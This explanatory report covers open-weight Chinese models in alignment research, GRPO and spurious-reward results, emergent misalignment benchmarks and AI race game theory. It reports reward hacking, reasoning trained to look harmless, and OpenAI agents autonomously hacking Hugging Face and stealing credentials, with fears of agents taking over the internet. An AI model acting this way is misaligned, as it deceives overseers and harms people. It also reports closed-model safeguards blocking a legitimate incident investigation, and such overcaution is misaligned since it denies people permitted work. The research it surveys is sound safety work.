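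In earlier work, researchers extracted artificial secrets by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, but this technique made the censored Qwen models' answers less honest.

### DeepSeek-R1's training recipe

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained its reasoning model o1, and hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1's weights, its visible reasoning and a detailed account of the training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The central method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and later used it to train R1-Zero, a trial version of R1 that learned to reason without any human-written examples:

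1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. Automatic rules reward each answer for being correct and for putting its reasoning between two markers.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage:

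advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose every answer uses the markers properly, so that only correctness matters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

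| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | (none) |

The method strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question, while the model learns nothing from questions it always answers correctly. To limit how much the model changes, the method caps the credit an answer can get for shifting a token's probability in a single update (clipping) and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

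R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. GRPO does not need the second large model that older methods train to predict rewards, so university groups can afford to use it on small models.

DeepSeek's account is also useful for studying reward hacking. The company did not use a trained model to grade reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit such graders in large-scale training. It needed trained graders to judge helpfulness in ordinary conversation, but in the last stage of R1's training it used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

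### What visible reasoning reveals

People can oversee a model more easily if its written reasoning shows what it is about to do. R1's development gives some reasons to doubt that this reasoning will stay readable. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained almost entirely for correct answers, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but the model slightly less capable. A developer under competitive pressure might not accept that loss of capability.

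DeepSeek's safety grader scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, while its helpfulness grader scored only the answer. R1 therefore learned to produce reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI has urged developers to be cautious with this kind of training, and outsiders know DeepSeek used it only because the company published its method. Casademunt and colleagues also cite a study that found R1 systematically suppresses or rewrites its reasoning on politically sensitive topics.

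R1's reasoning can still be informative. When Casademunt and colleagues put 16 factual questions before a sensitive one, R1 often remarked in its reasoning that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and then answered. The remark matches the change the researchers had made, which was to add those questions.

A later study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), mainly used Qwen2.5. It found that models given this kind of training were more likely to answer correctly in a few attempts, but models without it solved a wider range of problems when allowed many attempts. The training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

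In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reported a related result for arithmetic. Training with automatically checked rewards improved what the models wrote but did not change how they represented reasoning errors internally. If this is true of other subjects, a model's reasoning could look more careful after training without a matching change inside the model. The finding is a good reason to check written reasoning against the model's activations, though it does not show that written reasoning is usually false. Outsiders can make this check only with open weights.

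### Random rewards and other results that don't carry over

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) is the most important warning about relying on Qwen. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). With random rewards, models from two American families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse.

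Random rewards thus produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that real rewards did. If a team tested a new reward on Qwen2.5-Math and scores rose by 20 points, it would have learned almost nothing about the reward. The same is true of rewards meant to make a model honest or safe.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Suppose clipping stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so it never applies, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and likely tokens become even more likely. On this explanation, random rewards strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to work through problems in the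 style of computer code, which already helped it get them right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds instead that clipping under random rewards mainly affects how varied a model's answers are.

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, which is newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the standard chat format had lowered Qwen's starting score, so much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format.

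Memorised answers can't explain everything, because other models sometimes respond to random rewards too. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random rewards improved a Llama model's performance on two kinds of logic puzzle. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave OLMo 2 strings of random tokens and random rewards. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern. A prompt can apparently bring out a skill the model already has, and random updates then sometimes reinforce it.

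Whichever explanation is right, researchers should include a random-reward comparison, test at least one other model family and use problems written after the model was trained.

Alignment results vary between models too. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on emergent misalignment. They trained each on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Their score is

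(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from misbehaving 50 per cent of the time to 70 per cent would score 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The table shows the averages for six of the models.

| Model | Developer's country | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | France | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | United States | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 0.197 |
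| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | China | 0.001 |

Emergent misalignment would seem almost nonexistent to a team that used only Qwen3.8 and alarming to one that used only Ministral, but either impression could be a product of the methods. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the adapter that Domingues and colleagues trained changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have missed the parts of the model that matter for emergent misalignment. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than signs of misalignment.

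Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The training data probably explains much of this difference. Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used insecure code. Domingues and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion parameters, and insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers from these models on Betley's eight questions. Some of the other datasets, such as bad financial advice, worked much better on small models.

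Despite these differences, the field relies heavily on the Qwen family. All seven of the 2026 studies of emergent misalignment discussed here used Qwen models, and two of them (Haseeb and Tahir; Rao and colleagues) used no others.

### Older and smaller than the frontier

Even the best open models are weaker than the systems that most need aligning. In early 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

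The models in published experiments are usually further behind, because research takes time. Casademunt and colleagues' study came out in March 2026, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The version of R1 they tested scores 142 on the index, about a year's progress behind GPT-5.4, which scores 156. They used techniques that need access to the weights on only two small Qwen models, because the larger models would not fit on their hardware. They tested the larger models only with methods that don't need that access.

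An experiment's result can depend on the size of the model. Among open models trained on insecure code, emergent misalignment appeared consistently only in those with more than 200 billion parameters, so a team that trained only small models might have dismissed it as a quirk of GPT-4o. Encouraging results from small models warrant particular caution. A lie detector that fails on Qwen3-32B is unlikely to work on a superintelligence, but one that succeeds might still fail on a system that is better at predicting what its overseers look for.

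Methods developed on open models can transfer to other models better than the measurements made with them. Staff at a closed developer can rerun a university's experiment on their newest model, and outsiders can repeat it whenever a stronger open model appears. This works less well if automated research makes closed models improve much faster than open ones, because outsiders would then be studying systems less and less like those at the frontier.

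### Investigating an attack by AI agents

Open weights also proved useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models were responsible, but within a week OpenAI admitted that they were its own (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*).

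Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their paid interfaces, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

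Hugging Face reported that GLM-5.2 analysed the log and that a separate AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion. The South China Morning Post gave the Chinese model a larger role, crediting it with containing the attack (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*).

Hugging Face advised other organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. The model need not be Chinese, but in July 2026 most of the strongest candidates were. Hugging Face did not conclude that closed models should have weaker safeguards.

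## How a close rival changes the effort put into safety

Chinese models also affect alignment through competition, because a developer with a close rival is more likely to fall behind if it spends time on safety. Researchers have studied this effect with formal models since at least 2013. In most of these formal models, competition raises the risk of disaster, but results differ on whether a closer rival is always worse.

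### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
4. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

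A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The model uses the same units for capability and safety, so a team that drops every precaution gains one point. If doing so would save a developer a year, a lead of 0.1 is about five weeks and a lead of 0.5 is six months, which is close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models.

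Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The laggard has two options:

- It can concede. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so conceding is worth s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It then gets a payoff of 1 with about that probability, so undercutting is worth almost s − Δ.

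The laggard concedes as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's own payoff is s if it wins, so it wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to undercut it. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With an enmity of 0.5, the two leads give very different results:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff if it concedes | Laggard's payoff if it undercuts |
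|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but only sketch the reasoning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the safety level the laggard chooses, which is 1 − e times the leader's (0.1 in the first row). The laggard's score then equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

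The laggard never wins this race, but its presence makes the leader reckless. A Chinese developer could therefore make an American one less safe without overtaking it. Both teams also do worse than if they had taken every precaution. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. With full precautions, the same team would have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5.

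### More teams, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to a few cases, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
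|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best team's nearest rival tends to be closer. With µ at 2, the average lead is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

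Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. Teams cut corners to win when they know they are nearly level, and so does a team that knows it is weak. The last row shows that full information can be safer than partial information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

In this model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that rule with a probability. If one state's score is d points higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

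1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If the stronger state has an advantage of 0.1, it wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 99 per cent of the time when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

Decisiveness also affects whether open information makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut back on safety to get ahead if they find they are close. In the researchers' main example, where enmity is 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

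Mistaken beliefs about a rival can drive a race too. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Headlines about Kimi K3 suggest that something similar could happen when a new Chinese model comes out. Outsiders can also test China's open-weight models but not the strongest American ones. None of these race models covers a race in which only one side has good information about the other.

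### When better safety methods raise the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes conditions under which a better safety method could make disaster more likely, contrary to what alignment researchers generally assume. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

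In an example from a 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues, two states that are level, with an enmity of 0.3, choose between a weaker and a more powerful version of a technology. The weaker version causes a disaster in 5 per cent of attempts. Both states can settle for it if the powerful version causes a disaster in more than about 20 per cent of attempts. Otherwise, they deploy the powerful version.

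Suppose researchers reduce the powerful version's risk from 21 to 19 per cent. The risk the two states take on each attempt then rises from 5 to 19 per cent. If the powerful version's risk falls below about 17 per cent, even a state that is behind deploys the best version it has. After that, every further improvement reduces the overall risk, because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

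The effect therefore depends on how cautious the developers already were. A small improvement can backfire if it persuades them to deploy something they would have held back, but a large one usually helps. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would probably have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

This is a reason to make safety methods much better before relying on them, but it's a weak reason to keep them secret. The argument applies only where developers are withholding something because it is dangerous. The clearest current examples are models with strong hacking skills, and a modest improvement in safeguards could lead a company to put one on general sale.

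In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead never makes the race safer. In the newer model, a rival that catches up may become more careful, because it learns how to get the same performance more safely. The most dangerous laggard in this model is hostile and far enough behind to be desperate, but still capable enough to win with a gamble. A laggard gives up if it has little hope of winning, and waits if it has little hostility toward the leader.

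Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and a growing risk, and participants who fell behind were more likely to make them. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas a disaster with superintelligence would affect everyone.

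### How much a commercial race speeds things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers go, whereas the studies above model how careful they are. Three companies in the model take AI from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field, and each chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. This takes 18 months if they race, and 69 months if one rule sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their combined payoff.

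In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent when companies race and 4 per cent under the common rule. Two forces explain the difference. Companies compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and because they share the damage from a catastrophe, each bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds. Most of the difference comes from the commercial contest, although the exact share depends on which force Gan removes first.

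In the model, doing more safety research while racing helps much less than slowing down. If every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, because safety knowledge builds up mainly with time and a fast race leaves little time.

These figures are scenarios rather than estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies chose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows only what would follow if companies were racing this hard.

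It also includes no Chinese company, but one result is relevant to China. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they keep under the common rule. Chinese developers already publish a lot, although downloadable weights reveal less than a full account of how a developer trained the model. But American companies don't publish their findings this way, and the contest disappears only if the leaders do too.

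Six American companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such an agreement can reduce risk through better precautions, but it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from hurrying as before.

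### How well the assumptions fit AI

The models assume that safety work slows a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this condition explicit in its argument that two competing economies face a prisoner's dilemma if alignment slows the growth of capability. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both reduce alignment to the minimum they can get away with. The argument fails if alignment doesn't slow that growth.

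Competition from a close rival should encourage safety work that also improves the product, since customers pay for it. RLHF made chatbots far more useful, and a developer that stops its model from gaming its tests also gets a model that programs better. Other safety work slows a developer down, including long tests before release, limits on what a model may do, pauses in training, and research on problems that no customer has noticed yet. A close rival puts this second kind of work at risk, and it is the kind that matters most for superintelligence.

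*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that there is one winner and only the winner can cause a disaster. So far, several companies have stayed within weeks or months of one another and found customers, which suggests that the race is not very decisive yet. Recursive self-improvement could change that by turning a short lead into a large one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that a state might cut corners on safety merely because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive.

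The assumption that only the winner matters is more worrying, because it makes the race look safer than it is. A company that comes second would still finish its system a few months later, and that system could also escape control. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's precautions become more important. Each side benefits less from its own caution, and the loser tends to be less careful than the winner.

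Several models treat each country as a single player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, represents the United States and China as two identical players and lists the omission of private companies as a limitation. Neither government chooses how much testing an AI model gets. A two-player model also leaves out competition among companies within each country.

### A race that neither side can win

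*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to superintelligence because a country gains nothing from getting there first if it can't control the system. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make the race self-defeating. Losing control of such a powerful technology would be extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose the race could start a war to avoid losing, and whoever controlled the system could use it to undermine democracy at home.

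They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses invented payoffs for one country to show the difference.

| | Both hold back | Only the rival races | Only this country races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, but in the trust dilemma it makes sense only if the rival is likely to race too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above two-thirds, so even a self-interested country would hold back if it were confident enough that its rival was doing the same.

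*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Racing to the Precipice* reaches a less hopeful conclusion, even though a winner that causes a disaster gets nothing in its model either. If enmity is again 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and the leader takes every precaution, the laggard gets 0.5 by conceding. If it instead cuts its safety to just under 0.9, it wins with a disaster risk of little more than 10 per cent. Its expected payoff is then nearly 0.9, so it has good reason to defect.

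The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous a careful racer would be. Suppose neither team could raise the chance of success above 0.4 by racing, because the alignment methods do not exist yet. The laggard would then get at most 0.4 from breaking an agreement, less than the 0.5 it would get from letting the leader build a safe system later. The same two teams would now be in a trust dilemma.

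By this reasoning, the case against racing is strong for anyone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would probably escape control, but weak for anyone who puts the chance at 5 per cent. Leaders could also race knowing that the risk is high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. With an enmity of 0.5, a country would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent rather than let its rival win safely.

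A misaligned system can also be profitable for a while. Models that sometimes cheat on their tasks still sell well and would still be useful to an army. The harm from misalignment may appear suddenly at a much higher level of capability, and nobody knows what that level is. Two countries that both understood this danger could therefore still reach that level, even if each planned to stop just short of it.

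### China or the company across town

American executives often cite China as the reason they can't slow down. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, doubts this, arguing that since ChatGPT appeared, the strongest pressure on American companies seems to have come from one another.

The timing of releases supports her view. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in the two months before Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. The leading American company's nearest rival is usually another American company a few weeks behind, while the best Chinese models trail by months.

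Distance isn't everything, because enmity also counts. The condition from *Racing to the Precipice* can be applied to each rival separately, using that rival's own enmity, since the leader has to worry about how far the laggard would go to avoid losing. With invented figures, it looks like this:

| Rival | Leader's advantage | Rival's enmity | Highest safety level before the rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
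| American company | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chinese company, moderately hostile | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chinese company, extremely hostile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this example, the Chinese company constrains the leader as much as the American one does only if it considers the leader's safe victory no better than a disaster. If the gap narrowed, the Chinese company could be much less hostile and still constrain the leader as much.

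Company statements are consistent with Thorbecke's view but don't prove it. OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on safety standards. In June, Anthropic said that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" but that a pause would be very hard to enforce. Both statements imply that the company feels unable to slow down much alone, but they don't show which competitor it fears most. Companies also have a reason to emphasise China, because a foreign threat is a better argument against regulation than the fear of losing customers to a firm in the same city.

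Competition leaves AI companies some room for caution when releasing models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and Zhipu briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3. But these decisions required fairly small sacrifices. Anthropic's staff could still use Mythos Preview, so keeping it off sale did little to slow the company's research. If a company stopped training a stronger model while its rivals continued, that would be much better evidence that it could resist competitive pressure.

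Competition between American companies may explain most of their daily haste, but China probably has more influence on what the American government allows. In Gan's model, one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Washington could impose such a rule on American companies, which would relieve most of the pressure they put on each other. But competition with China makes it harder for the government to restrain them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

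### A DeepSeek engineer on why he races

Chinese developers feel competitive pressure too. Liu Shengyu, who writes kernels at DeepSeek (the low-level programs that make a model run fast on its chips), described this pressure in unusual detail in a personal essay. He published it on 13 September 2026, after the release of V4.1-Flash, and it spread widely in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it for ChinaTalk in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

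Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. The better his programs are, the faster DeepSeek's models improve and the sooner they replace him, which he calls a "technological paradox", according to Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026). He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", because if he slowed down, other companies' models would still advance and end his career.

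The logic of the formal models also applies to this one employee, who would lose something by holding back and change almost nothing. But the losses he describes differ from those in the models. He worries about his craft and his career, and about a future in which a few companies control the best AI while everyone else makes do with weak systems. In the passages that Zhang translates, he does not mention losing control of AI.

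Liu is especially hostile to the American company Anthropic. He writes that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suggests that Liu probably sees it as a fair reply to the harsh accusations that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made against the Chinese system. Taken literally, the comparison puts Liu's enmity close to 1, meaning that he would consider a safe victory by Anthropic hardly better than a disaster. At that level of enmity, even a six-month lead in the earlier example would leave the leader with a safety level of only 0.5.

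Liu's essay is one engineer's view, and DeepSeek had neither publicly supported it nor asked him to remove it when Zhang wrote about it five days later. But most comments on Chinese technology forums supported him. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI risk as alarmism. Zhang concludes that the Chinese engineers with the closest ties to American AI researchers are starting to see those researchers as driven purely by anti-Chinese ideology.

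If she is right, rivalry does damage that the models leave out. In those models, both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is and disagree only about who should win. If Chinese engineers come to see warnings about loss of control as a tactic for holding China back, they will discount the danger itself. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent will take few precautions, however close its rival is.

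Liu also says in the essay that he stays at DeepSeek because it makes powerful AI cheap and open, which he hopes will stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Someone with that motive might work faster as Anthropic's lead grew, like the desperate laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Not everyone at DeepSeek describes the race as a contest with rivals. In November another of its engineers, Gao Xi, said that publishing DeepInfer, the software that runs the company's models for customers, would help AGI arrive sooner. Gao added that "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). A developer that thinks this way would hurry even if it had no competitors.

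## Safety strategies that depend on staying ahead

A developer that is far enough ahead can stop to work on safety and still finish first. Many American plans for superintelligence rely on this. American companies would build a lead over China, helped by export controls, then slow down to work on alignment once their models became dangerous. The main weakness of these plans is that the lead is probably much shorter than the time alignment would take.

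### Spending a lead

If a leader is L months ahead and safety work delays it by d months, its lead shrinks to L − d months, provided the follower keeps the same pace. Recent estimates of the lead range from about three months (Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro) to eight (CAISI, for DeepSeek V4).

| Delay for safety | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 | 6.5 |
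| 3 months | 0 | 5 |
| 6 months | −3 | 2 |
| 12 months | −9 | −4 |
| 24 months | −21 | −16 |

A negative number means that the follower has overtaken the leader. Uncertainty about the size of the lead is a problem in itself. A government that believed it had an eight-month lead and used up six months would end up three months behind if its lead was really only three months.

Automated research increases how much progress a developer makes each month. Suppose AI speeds up research fivefold once it can do most of the work, and the leader reaches that point three months before the follower. When the follower gets there, the leader has made 15 months' worth of progress at the old speed. With an eight-month lead, it has made 40 months' worth. But the leader also gives up five months' worth of progress for each month it waits, so it will be least willing to wait at the stage when it had planned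 to use its lead.

The same AI could speed up safety research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that working out how to align a superintelligence would take people two years without AI's help:

| Speed of safety research | Months needed | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 | −21 | −16 |
| 2 times | 12 | −9 | −4 |
| 5 times | 4.8 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
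| 10 times | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Even if safety research had sped up just as much, neither lead in the table would be long enough.

AI may well speed up safety research less than capabilities research. A computer can check whether a new training method raises a model's score, but not whether an alignment method has worked on a system that might be hiding something. People would also have to trust the AI that does the safety research, and that AI might itself be misaligned.

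### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

The best-known version of the plan comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Two developments convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, after which he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

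He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need their governments' support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
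3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show much more of what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

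According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down AI development only by the amount of their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. He expects those projects to take alignment risks that American companies avoid. If nothing went wrong, he expects they would be able to dominate democracies militarily.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is too short to allow an extra year or two. To get that time, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and Amodei wants to try both.

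The lead over China is also shared by several American companies, so one that paused alone would lose its place to an American rival before a Chinese one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

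### Six weeks, or three days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out what a law could require. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The government would pace development at the frontier, and a speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

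Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

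Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the forecasting group AI Futures Project's model that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

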